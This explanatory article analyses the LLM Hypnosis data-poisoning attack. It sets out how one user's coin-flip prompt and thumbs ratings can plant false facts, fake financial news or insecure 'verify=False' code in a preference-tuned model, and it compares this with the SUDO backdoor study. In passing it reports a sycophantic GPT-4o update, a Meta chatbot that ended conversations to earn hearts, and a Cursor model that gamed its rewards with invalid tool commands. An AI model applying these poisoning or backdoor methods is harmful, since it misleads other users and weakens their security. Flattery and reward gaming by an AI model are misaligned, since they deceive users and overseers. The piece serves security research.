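# LLM Hypnosis: How One User's Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings Can Poison a Language Model for Everyone

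## What is the LLM Hypnosis attack, and how does user feedback reach a model's training?

LLM Hypnosis is a data-poisoning attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In data poisoning, an attacker slips material into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker in LLM Hypnosis is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the replies. If the company then trains the model on those ratings, the change in behavior reaches everyone who uses it.

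The running example is the wag, an animal that does not exist. The attacker wants the model to say that the wag lives in the African jungle and likes eating apples. The attacker writes a prompt telling the model to flip a coin between this claim and the true statement that no such species exists, then clicks thumbs-up when the false one comes out (or thumbs-down when the true one does), and repeats this many times. After the next round of training, the model is more likely to present the wag as a real animal to people who never saw the attacker's prompt. In the 2026 version of the experiments, a model that had to pick between a true and a false answer about such invented things picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Using an invented animal helps isolate the attack's effect, because the model could hardly have learned the claim anywhere else. The same method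 also planted false financial news and pushed a model towards code with a known security flaw.

Almog Hilel, Idan Shenfeld, Jacob Andreas and Leshem Choshen published *LLM Hypnosis* in July 2025. A revised version followed in 2026 with a fifth author, Riddhi Bhagwat, an undergraduate in Andreas's research group at MIT. Bhagwat lists a poster presentation at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The revised *LLM Hypnosis* has a new subtitle, *Characterizing the Fragility of RLHF Against Unprivileged Knowledge Injection*, and weaker results where the model answers in its own words, so it matters which version a figure comes from. The researchers say they have contacted major providers about the problem. Their attack works through training, whereas the "model hypnosis" in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's *Model Hypnosis* (2026) comes from weak cues in prompts.

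### How a rating changes a model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, then post-train it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does post-training. The company fine-tunes the pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using one or more "reward signals", and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

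Preference tuning trains a model to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. The best-known family of preference tuning methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but LLM Hypnosis uses "RLHF" to mean preference tuning in general.

A model writes too many replies during training for people to rate them all, so developers often train a second model, called the reward model, on human ratings. The reward model estimates how a person would score each new reply, and those scores guide the chatbot's training. In this setup, a user's rating affects the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model.

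Two newer methods don't need a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single replies labeled good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is already a label of this kind, so KTO suits an experiment on user feedback, and most of the LLM Hypnosis experiments use it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods limit how far the model drifts by comparing it with a frozen copy from before the tuning.

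In all of these methods, a rating does not record whether the user was judging a reply's tone, length or facts, and the update applies to the whole reply.

### Why user feedback looked safe

Rating a chatbot's replies seems a poor way to attack the model, for two reasons. First, a popular chatbot collects ratings from a great many people, so one person's votes should have little effect. The second reason rests on a view of preference tuning that LLM Hypnosis rejects in its 2026 abstract. On this view, tuning adjusts style, such as how polite or long the replies are, while factual knowledge comes from pretraining and doesn't change.

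LLM Hypnosis stresses that users do not write the replies they rate. A privileged attacker, who can write training examples directly, could add a false sentence about wags and mark it as good. An unprivileged attacker can only rate what the model has produced, and has nothing to reward if the model never produces the false sentence. The coin-flip prompt is a way around this obstacle. The results also count against what the paper describes as a common assumption, that a model will not carry behaviour from a contrived context, such as a game of heads or tails, into ordinary conversation.

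None of these reasons depends on ratings staying out of training. They do get in, and several companies have described how.

### What happened to GPT-4o

In the best-known case, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic with an update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

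OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The LLM Hypnosis paper cites the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, OpenAI confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models, and blamed too strong a focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs data from ChatGPT.

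It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The same update also changed the handling of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because user feedback can favour agreeable replies, OpenAI said it "likely" amplified the shift.

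As far as OpenAI's account goes, this case involved ordinary ratings from ordinary users, not an attack. It shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data reached the training of a leading model, probably with enough weight to matter. It doesn't show whether one determined person could have steered the result. It is also consistent with the view that preference tuning affects a model's manner, since that is what changed.

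More worryingly, OpenAI's review process did not stop the launch. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. General tests like these would be even less likely to find a false belief about one obscure animal. Sycophancy shows up in conversations on almost any subject, while the false belief would show up only when somebody asked about that animal.

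### What the policies permit, and what the companies report

Under OpenAI's current policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, it does not train on data from its business products or the API (the interface developers use to access the models).

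Anthropic has a similar arrangement. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists material that users submit through the thumbs button separately from chats covered by the general training setting. Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but its *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for explicit feedback. When a user clicks a thumbs button, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Owners of team and enterprise accounts can switch the button off for their members.

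The whole conversation includes the attacker's prompt and the reply, both of which the attack requires. Anthropic also removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using it, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This helps privacy but may weaken security, because a common origin is the simplest sign that several hundred odd ratings came from one person. Any check for that would have to happen before Anthropic removes the link.

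Still, "may" only expresses permission, so it doesn't establish whether any particular model was trained on thumbs-up ratings. Some evidence on that comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary includes a question about data from user interactions.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it did not train the model on users' interactions with it, but did use data from its other services, such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The summary does not mention ratings. In its own *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic reports using both kinds of data to train Claude Opus 5, and names the thumbs buttons as one way a user's chats may enter training. Anthropic also lists "preference data"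 from reinforcement learning among the training text, without specifying whose preferences.

Both companies report training their 2026 models on data from users. Neither discloses whether a thumbs-up served as a reward, or how much it counted. The summaries give little detail in general. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, an independent assessment, AI Accountability Lab gives these two a C+ and a C for transparency, and a D+ each for usefulness.

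### Meta's hearts

The most detailed account of the full path from a click to a changed model comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where a user can press on a reply and choose a heart, the "Love" reaction. They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with users remaining active in their second week. They then trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.

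To check the reward model, the team used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried those versions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Next, the team used the score as a reward in training, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live traffic. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% relative to the baseline. With three times that weight, it rose by 28%, but the model also began to end conversations for no good reason, with repeated goodbyes. Farewells had attracted hearts in the training data.

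The impressive 0.95 measures only how well the reward model predicts hearts, and a heart doesn't guarantee that a reply is true. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and that training on it mainly changed the chatbot's personality. The personality change again fits the view that feedback is about style.

The team's figures weaken the idea that one user's feedback is lost among that of millions. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, but the team raised the share of hearts to 10% of the training examples. A user who gives hearts therefore competes for influence mostly with the few others who do, and much less with everyone else who chats.

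Han and colleagues also did little to clean the data. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the team tried to filter out examples that taught the model to avoid refusing. Filtering helped only marginally, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward model to correct for them. That may work for harmful requests, but a safety reward model would be unlikely to catch a harmless-looking falsehood about an animal.

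The LLM Hypnosis experiments trained a model directly on the ratings, whereas Meta used the hearts through a reward model, alongside two other reward models. The attack's effect may therefore not be as strong in Meta's set-up.

### Feedback without a button

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding model, Composer, on how users behave, so they do not have to rate anything. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process; Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description to March 2026. Cursor puts a version of the model into service and collects billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from its interactions with users. It converts signals in this data into rewards, such as whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. It then updates the model, tests it and,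 if the results are good, releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

In a live comparison, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The loop also favoured invalid tool commands on tasks Composer was likely to fail, because Cursor at first discarded examples containing such commands, and a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor now counts these commands as failures.

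Jackson and colleagues think that real users make this kind of gaming easier to catch than a simulated benchmark does, because people who are trying to get work done are hard to fool. That is a fair point about users who want working code, but someone who wanted insecure code in other people's projects could keep a bad edit and never complain. In the signals that Cursor describes, this person would look like a satisfied customer. It is unclear whether one such person could change the model's behavior. Cursor's signal is noisy and needs large batches before it shows any progress, which should make a lone attack harder, and the LLM Hypnosis experiments tested only explicit ratings.

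## How can votes on a coin-flip prompt change the answers everyone gets?

The threat model in *LLM Hypnosis* (what the attacker can and cannot do) breaks each exchange into three steps. The attacker picks a prompt, x. The model samples a reply, y, with some replies more probable than others, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The attacker then gives the reply a rating, f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Each rated exchange (x, y, f) can become a training example.

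The attacker cannot edit the reply, change other people's examples or choose how the company trains the model. Most earlier work on poisoned feedback assumed an attacker who could also write the replies. The attacker's goal is to make the model likely to give the poisoned response, "a wag is an animal from the African jungle", when somebody else types the target prompt, "What is a wag?"

### From a coin flip to a new model

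First, the attacker sends the coin-flip prompt, which asks the model to reply with either the false sentence or a healthy alternative, without explanation. The model's random sampling takes the place of a coin flip. Because the reply doesn't mention a coin, it looks just like an answer to an ordinary question about wags.

The attack has two forms. In Flip, the prompt contains only the coin-flip instruction. In Flip+Q, the attacker also adds the target question, so the prompt ends with "What is a wag?"

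Next, the attacker rates the reply and repeats the exchange many times. The company pools these ratings with everyone else's.

Honest users don't outvote the attacker here, because nobody else is rating replies to this coin-flip prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when raters disagree about two possible replies to the same prompt, a KTO update with equal weight on good and bad ratings favours the majority's choice, and on this prompt the attacker is the majority. Other users' ratings concern other subjects, so they may weaken the attack's effect but don't contradict the attacker's ratings.

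Finally, the company tunes the model on the pooled ratings and releases the new version to all its users.

The experiments simulated the ratings. A script built the training sets and assigned the labels by rule, so nobody had to submit hundreds of ratings in a live chatbot.

### What makes a rated reply useful to the attacker

The researchers look for a poisoned example whose prompt resembles the target prompt, so that changing the model's answer to one also changes its answer to the other. The poisoned response should be reasonably likely but not certain, because a thumbs-up has little effect on a model that already gives that response every time.

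How much training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another depends on more than the words the prompts share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for this change, taken from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. The change is roughly a product of several factors, including the strength of the training signal on the first prompt and the extent to which the same parameter adjustments affect the answers to both prompts. If this second factor is close to zero, even a strong signal from the coin-flip prompt will leave the answer to the plain question almost unchanged.

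### The loss function

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. *LLM Hypnosis* writes the KTO loss as

L_KTO(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f β ( r_θ(x, y) − z₀(x) ) ) ]

where

r_θ(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

z₀(x) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for the average over all rated examples.
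- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in the frozen copy from before tuning.
- r_θ is the "reward". It is zero if the reply is as likely as before, positive if it has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- z₀ is a reference point. It measures how far the model's replies to the prompt have drifted overall from those of the frozen copy.
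- β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the reward moves away from the reference point. The experiments use 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the reply becomes more likely. After a thumbs-down, f reverses the sign, so the loss falls as the reply becomes less likely. Calculating z₀ exactly would be too slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate one value for each small batch of examples and hold it fixed during the update.

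DPO uses the same kind of reward but compares two replies. Its loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, is

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β r_θ(x, y_w) − β r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. Thumbs ratings do not come in pairs, so a company using DPO would have to match an upvoted reply with a downvoted reply to the same prompt. The coin-flip prompt readily supplies both.

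### Why even odds help

According to the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, the attack selects prompts with an initial reward near zero. This helps the attacker because the KTO update contains the factor σ(1 − σ), which is largest when the reward equals the reference point and shrinks towards zero as the reward moves far from it in either direction.

However, this applies to every prompt, not only the coin-flip one. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so π_θ / π_ref is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The reward is therefore zero and the factor is 1/4 for every reply to every prompt. Rewards can differ between prompts only after training has begun to change the model.

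Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the shrinking factor may help KTO ignore mislabeled feedback, because a wrongly praised reply may have a very negative reward. The factor would probably offer little protection here, because poisoned examples start with full weight and honest users are unlikely to give ratings that push the reward for a sentence about wags to an extreme.

Even odds help the attacker because a vote can then shift the model's choice more. A simplified calculation, which does not come from *LLM Hypnosis*, illustrates this. Suppose the model can give only two replies to the attacker's prompt, a poisoned one with probability p and a healthy one with probability 1 − p. The attacker rates every reply. Training adjusts the log-odds of the poisoned reply, log(p / (1 − p)), which rise as that reply becomes more likely.

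With probability p, the poisoned reply appears and gets a thumbs-up. This pushes the log-odds up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so the push is small if the reply was already near certain. With probability 1 − p, the healthy reply appears and gets a thumbs-down. This also pushes the log-odds up, by an amount proportional to p. The expected push from one rated reply is therefore proportional to

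p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5. The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports how often three models gave the poisoned response to the attack prompt. The table shows the formula's results for these measured rates and for three hypothetical cases.

| Case | Probability of the poisoned response | Expected push, 2p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 1% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 0.49 |
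| Qwen 2.5-7B | 46.67% | 0.50 |
| Even odds | 50% | 0.50 |
| Zephyr-7B | 68% | 0.44 |
| Almost always | 99% | 0.02 |

The model does not have to produce the two sentences equally often. Zephyr-7B, the small open model that the researchers used for their poisoning experiments, favours the false sentence by about two to one, yet the expected push is still 87% of the maximum. Votes on answers to the plain question would have much less effect. If a model called the wag a jungle animal once in 10,000 answers, the push per rated answer would be about 2,500 times weaker than at even odds.

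The researchers prompted GPT-5 but did not train it on poisoned feedback. Its 43% result shows that a much more capable model will also follow the coin-flip prompt, so an attacker would have an answer to upvote. It does not show that those votes would change what GPT-5 tells other people about wags.

The formula also assumes that the attacker rates every reply. An attacker who gave only thumbs-up ratings could wait for a rare false reply, and each vote would then have a larger effect, proportional to 1 − p. But if false replies had probability p = 0.01, the attacker would need an average of 100 prompts per vote, compared with two at even odds. Even odds therefore help the attacker mainly by reducing the number of prompts needed, rather than the number of votes.

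For DPO, the same expression arises for a different reason. The company needs one reply of each kind, and two sampled replies differ with probability exactly 2p(1 − p). *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) generalizes this to reinforcement learning with success-or-failure rewards, where the expected number of pairs with one success and one failure among N attempts at a task is N(N − 1)p(1 − p).

Other work on reinforcement learning supports the same pattern. *VICO* (2026) derives a learning signal proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so the signal is strongest for tasks the model gets right half the time. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt contributes almost nothing to training when the rewards for its replies hardly vary, whether they are all high or all low.

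That result suggests a difficulty for the attacker if the company uses a separate reward model. The attacker's votes might teach the reward model to score the false sentence highly. But if the company then trained the chatbot only on plain questions, the chatbot would almost never produce that sentence, so the high score would rarely affect its training. The coin flip's even odds would help the attacker at this stage only if the company also used coin-flip prompts to train the chatbot.

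### From the coin flip to the plain question

The calculation explains why votes can change how a model answers the coin-flip prompt, but not why the change should reach people who simply ask what a wag is.

*LLM Hypnosis* hypothesizes that appending "What is a wag?" to the prompt helps because the model may come to associate the poisoned response with the question itself, and then prefer that response when the question appears alone. Flip+Q outscored Flip in the forced-choice test, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

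The model could instead learn only how to answer coin-flip prompts, which would be equally consistent with the votes. The votes might even be consistent with the rule "choose heads", since the sample training examples in the paper's appendix pair heads with the poisoned response.

Research on fine-tuning gives some reason to expect such a narrow lesson. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without it, though often still in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so there was less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

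A coin-flip prompt similarly makes the false sentence unsurprising, because the prompt contains it. But the parallel is imperfect. A fair coin explains why the false sentence appears half the time, but not why the votes favour it every time, so the model still has to learn that preference.

Even an irrelevant prompt can limit when a model shows what it has learned. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe models that show a trait mainly when a fixed pattern from their training prompts is present. In one experiment, irrelevant training prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits in later tests. In another, such prompts made the traits spread more widely. Varying the wording of a training prompt often made traits depend less on it. Riché and Warncke used only one random seed per result, so the differences between experiments may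 partly reflect chance.

Other evidence points towards wider transfer. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models under different system prompts, the background instructions that precede a conversation. New habits tended to spread further when the system prompt kept the model close to its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions. Distance from that persona correlated with how narrowly a habit stayed in its training context, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They also cite an OpenAI case in which rewarding a chatbot for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led it to mention goblins under other personas.

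An attacker using an ordinary chatbot would normally be talking to its default persona, so this account makes transfer more plausible. But Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, while the coin-flip instruction is in the user's message. Most of the evidence on both sides also comes from models trained on example replies rather than on thumbs ratings.

The forced-choice test can overstate transfer. Like the coin-flip prompt, it gives the model a poisoned sentence and a healthy one, so a model that had learned only which of the two to pick could look thoroughly poisoned. An open-ended test is more demanding because the model gets only the question and has to produce the false claim itself. In the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, open-ended answers after small-scale training tended to revert to what the model had learned before, as one would expect if the training had mainly taught it how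 to handle the coin flip.

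## How well did the attack work in the experiments?

The poisoned models often picked the attacker's false claim when a test offered it as an option, but they rarely generated it in open-ended answers. The exception was insecure code, which the model also wrote in response to open-ended requests.

### The standard run

Most of the results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, which has about seven billion parameters. The researchers also checked results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. For the standard run in the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, they tuned Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 200 were replies to the attacker's prompts, called poisoned examples. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot replies, and represented feedback from ordinary users.

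The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of tuning that freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They trained on the data once, in batches of 33 examples. A run took less than an hour on one high-end chip.

A typical question in the forced-choice test was "Which of the following statements about Wag is correct?" In the open-ended test, GPT-4o judged whether the reply was poisoned. The researchers also ran TinyMMLU, a short version of a broad exam-style benchmark, to see whether the model had lost general ability.

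The researchers compared several hundred of GPT-4o's verdicts with their own and found complete agreement. However, they had used earlier inconsistent verdicts to improve GPT-4o's instructions, so agreement on new answers might be a little lower.

### When the model had to choose

In the paper's 2026 version, Zephyr picked the false statement about invented things, such as the wag, 5% of the time before the attack. The rate rose to 51% with Flip and to 65% with Flip+Q, which adds the plain question. It reached 97% with a privileged attacker, who could also write the replies. Even that attack hardly affected general ability, as the TinyMMLU score went from 63.2% to 62.9%.

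One person could give 200 ratings in a day, so the rise from 5% to 65% is worrying. It is less clear how much Flip+Q improves on Flip. The 2025 version of *LLM Hypnosis* gives no error bars, partly on the grounds that the effects are large. That is a fair reason to omit them for the rise to 65%, but a weaker one for the 14-point gap between Flip+Q and Flip.

The test may also have been easier than it sounds. According to the appendix, the researchers split their questions and answers into training and test sets, but the sample configuration lists one file of invented facts for use in both. Some test questions may therefore have offered the model a sentence that training had already rewarded word for word, and recognizing a familiar sentence is easier than learning a fact.

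The second target was financial news. The researchers planted four false headlines, including a one-day 9% fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency 1.5-percentage-point rise in US interest rates. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and used up to 10,000 ordinary ones, with 240 training runs per setting.

In the 2025 version, the model chose the false headline 85% of the time when 1,000 poisoned examples were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones, compared with a baseline of about 27%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 32%. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives a different main figure for fake news, 86.7% with Flip+Q.

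The third target was Python code that fetches data from a website. The attacker wanted the model to include the setting `verify=False`, which turns off the check that the site is genuine and makes the traffic easier to intercept. After the attack, the model chose the insecure option 53% of the time. The appendix describes a three-option format for such tests (a poisoned answer, a generic one and a healthy one). If the 53% comes from that format, random guessing would pick the insecure option a third of the time rather than half.

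The two versions also differ on the training data behind the code result. The 2025 version describes 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them (40%) poisoned, and the 2026 version describes 2,000 examples, 200 of them (10%) poisoned. *LLM Hypnosis* concludes that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift the model's code, which fits the 2026 description much better.

### Why ordinary feedback diluted the attack so little

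The news experiment is the best evidence on whether many honest users would drown out one attacker. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 ordinary examples cut the poisoned share of the data from 33% to 9%. This weakened the attack, but only from a 58-point rise over the baseline to a 41-point rise. If the effect had been proportional to the poisoned share, the rise would have shrunk to about 16 points.

The 2026 version suggests an explanation based on gradients, the adjustments to the model's parameters computed from each example. In one pass through the data, the model trains on each example once, so 200 poisoned examples produce 200 small adjustments towards the false claim. Adding unrelated data lengthens training but does not remove any of those adjustments.

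Training in batches complicates this only slightly. In the news experiment, when 1,000 of 3,000 examples are poisoned, each batch of 33 contains about 11 of them, over 91 updates. When 1,000 of 11,000 are poisoned, each batch contains about 3, over 333 updates. The model still trains on the same 1,000 poisoned examples, spread over more updates. The ordinary examples concern other subjects, so they do little to cancel the effect of the poisoned ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough in pretraining. The same explanation would fit that result.

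There is probably a limit, though. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean ones, and found that more clean data weakened the attack once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With batches of 33, that would happen below a poisoned share of about 3%. The lowest share behind the news figures is 9%, well above that.

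The two versions also disagree about the ratio of poisoned to ordinary examples behind the 73% result. The 2025 version gives it as 1:10, which matches the 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary examples used. The 2026 version gives it as 1:100, but that would require 100,000 ordinary examples, ten times the largest amount in the experiment, so 1:10 must be right. The difference matters because at 1:100 only about one batch in three would contain a poisoned example, and a 73% success rate would be much stronger evidence that dilution does not help against the attack. On a popular chatbot, other users' feedback would dilute one person's votes far below either ratio.

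The poster for *LLM Hypnosis* goes further and states that ordinary preference data helps the poisoned behavior generalize. An experiment by Clarke and colleagues also showed that some clean data can strengthen a poison. They trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to prompts that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

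That result does not support the poster's claim. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the added lists with general instruction data, and UltraFeedback is much closer to general instruction data than to clean examples about wags. Moreover, the habit that the clean lists strengthened was tied to the name Michael. The equivalent here would be a habit tied to the coin-flip instruction, which ordinary users never type. The comparison is loose, though, because the models Clarke and colleagues trained learned from example replies rather than ratings.

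### When the model had to answer for itself

The 2026 version adds open-ended results, and for false facts they are far weaker.

| Planted content | Source | Forced-choice test | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things, privileged attacker | 2026 version | 97% | 93% |
| Invented things, Flip+Q | 2026 version | 65% | Tended to revert to earlier answers |
| Invented things, Flip+Q | Poster | 65% | 11% |
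| Financial news | 2026 version | 73% | Tended to revert to earlier answers |
| Financial news, Flip+Q | Poster | 86.7% | 8% |
| Insecure code | 2026 version | 53% | 60% |

With up to 5,000 training examples, models attacked through ratings tended to answer questions about the invented animals and the news much as they had before the attack. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the rate of poisoned answers reached 16%. The poster reports 11% and 8% for an unspecified "large training data volume", so these figures are hard to reconcile with the 16%.

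Preference tuning can teach a model a false fact, because the privileged attacker got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers. The unprivileged attacker, who could only vote, lost about a third of that attacker's success rate in the forced-choice test and nearly all of it in the open-ended one. This is probably because the privileged attacker trains the model on the plain question, while the unprivileged attacker's examples all contain a coin flip. The result fits the worry that the model mainly learns which of two sentences to pick.

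The open-ended and forced-choice results are not perfectly comparable, because the open-ended experiments used three passes through the data and a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The researchers also tried mixing several versions of the attack prompt, such as picking a random bit or playing heads and tails. This raised open-ended success by about 2.5% compared with a single wording, but made no significant difference in the forced-choice test.

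Based on the preliminary run, an attacker would therefore need thousands of ratings to get the false claim about wags into about one in six answers. Someone with patience or a script could still submit that many, but it is far more than a few hundred clicks.

Code may have turned out differently for two reasons, though both are guesses. First, the attack prompt for code begins with an ordinary request to write a program, and the rated reply is a whole program, so the examples look more like the replies that the attacker wants other users to get. In the other experiments, the reply only repeats one of two sentences from the prompt. Second, programmers use `verify=False` as a shortcut in real code, so Zephyr had probably seen it many times in pretraining. Making a model use a familiar setting more often should be easier than teaching it about a new animal. How much of the 60% is due to the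 attack depends on how often Zephyr used the setting beforehand. Even so, code looks like the most practical use of the attack.

### Does it work with DPO?

The abstract of the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* says the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, and concludes that the vulnerability does not depend on the loss function. With DPO, the attack scored 11% in the forced-choice test and 5% in the open-ended test. The researchers call these results comparable to those with KTO.

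That is roughly true of the open-ended results for false facts, which are low with both methods, but not of the forced-choice results, where the main KTO figures run from 51% to 85%. The 11% may be a rise of 11 points rather than a final rate, because the methods section defines success as a "probability shift" towards the poisoned option. Even then, it would be well below the 60-point rise that Flip+Q produced with KTO.

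Other work helps explain the low open-ended score. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a privileged attack through DPO, in which poisoned training pairs taught models to express a negative view of AI when a prompt touched on the subject. The poisoned pairs made up 10% of the data, and the models were trained with LoRA for one pass. They learned to prefer the poisoned reply in nearly all the training pairs, but on new prompts Pythia-2.8B expressed the negative view only 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B only 7%.

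One possible reason is that DPO can widen the gap in probability between two replies by making the rejected one less likely, without making the preferred one likely enough for the model to write it.

The low forced-choice score is harder to explain, since choosing between two replies is close to what DPO trains a model to do. The preference may have been limited to the coin-flip prompts, or the training may have been too weak to have much effect. Different settings might make the attack stronger, so the result does not show that DPO is safe. But the claim that the attack works equally well with both methods has little support.

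### How far the experiments resemble a real service

Zephyr's developers had already tuned it on UltraFeedback, the same dataset that these experiments used to represent ordinary users' feedback. Much of that feedback therefore repeated what the model had already learned, and may have interfered less with the effect of the poisoned feedback than new feedback would. A company training on recent user ratings would be using feedback its model had not seen before.

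The simulation also included no honest ratings of answers about the attacker's subjects. This is realistic for the wag, because no one else would ask about it. But many people ask chatbots about interest rates, unemployment and Python code, and some of them rate the answers. Their ratings would counteract the attacker's in a way that unrelated examples do not. The news and code results, which concern the more harmful uses of the attack, are therefore the most likely to shrink in a real service.

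The scripted training data was also tidier than a live chatbot's replies might be. *LLM Hypnosis* describes the replies as samples from the model, but the script paired prompts with prepared replies. The sample configuration for the wag specifies ten invented facts and five healthy answers, and the script repeats entries until the training set is large enough. A live chatbot might add a remark about the coin, explain that it cannot flip one, or give both answers, and a thumbs-up would then reward those words too.

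In the 2025 version, the researchers acknowledge that they tested only two factual prompts, four headlines and one code vulnerability, all with KTO on one model, and that the particular content may have influenced the results. The 2026 version adds the DPO run and the checks on Qwen. The researchers also note that companies may already filter feedback in ways that would stop the attack, whereas the experiments passed every poisoned rating straight into training.

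## How does it compare with other poisoning of preference data, and what could stop it?

Researchers had been poisoning preference data for more than a year before LLM Hypnosis appeared. Most of them assumed the attacker was an annotator paid by the developer to compare replies.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator with nearly the same powers as the attacker in LLM Hypnosis. The annotator writes a prompt, sees two replies from the model and marks one as better, but cannot edit either. The annotator adds a secret word, "SUDO", to harmful requests and marks the more harmful reply as better. This aims to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, so that anyone who knows the word could get the finished model to comply with harmful requests.

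Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took a public Anthropic dataset, added the trigger to some conversations and swapped their preferred and rejected replies. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer reply from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the chatbot itself stayed safe until the poisoned share reached about 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations. An attack on a single topic, such as murder, needed 3%.

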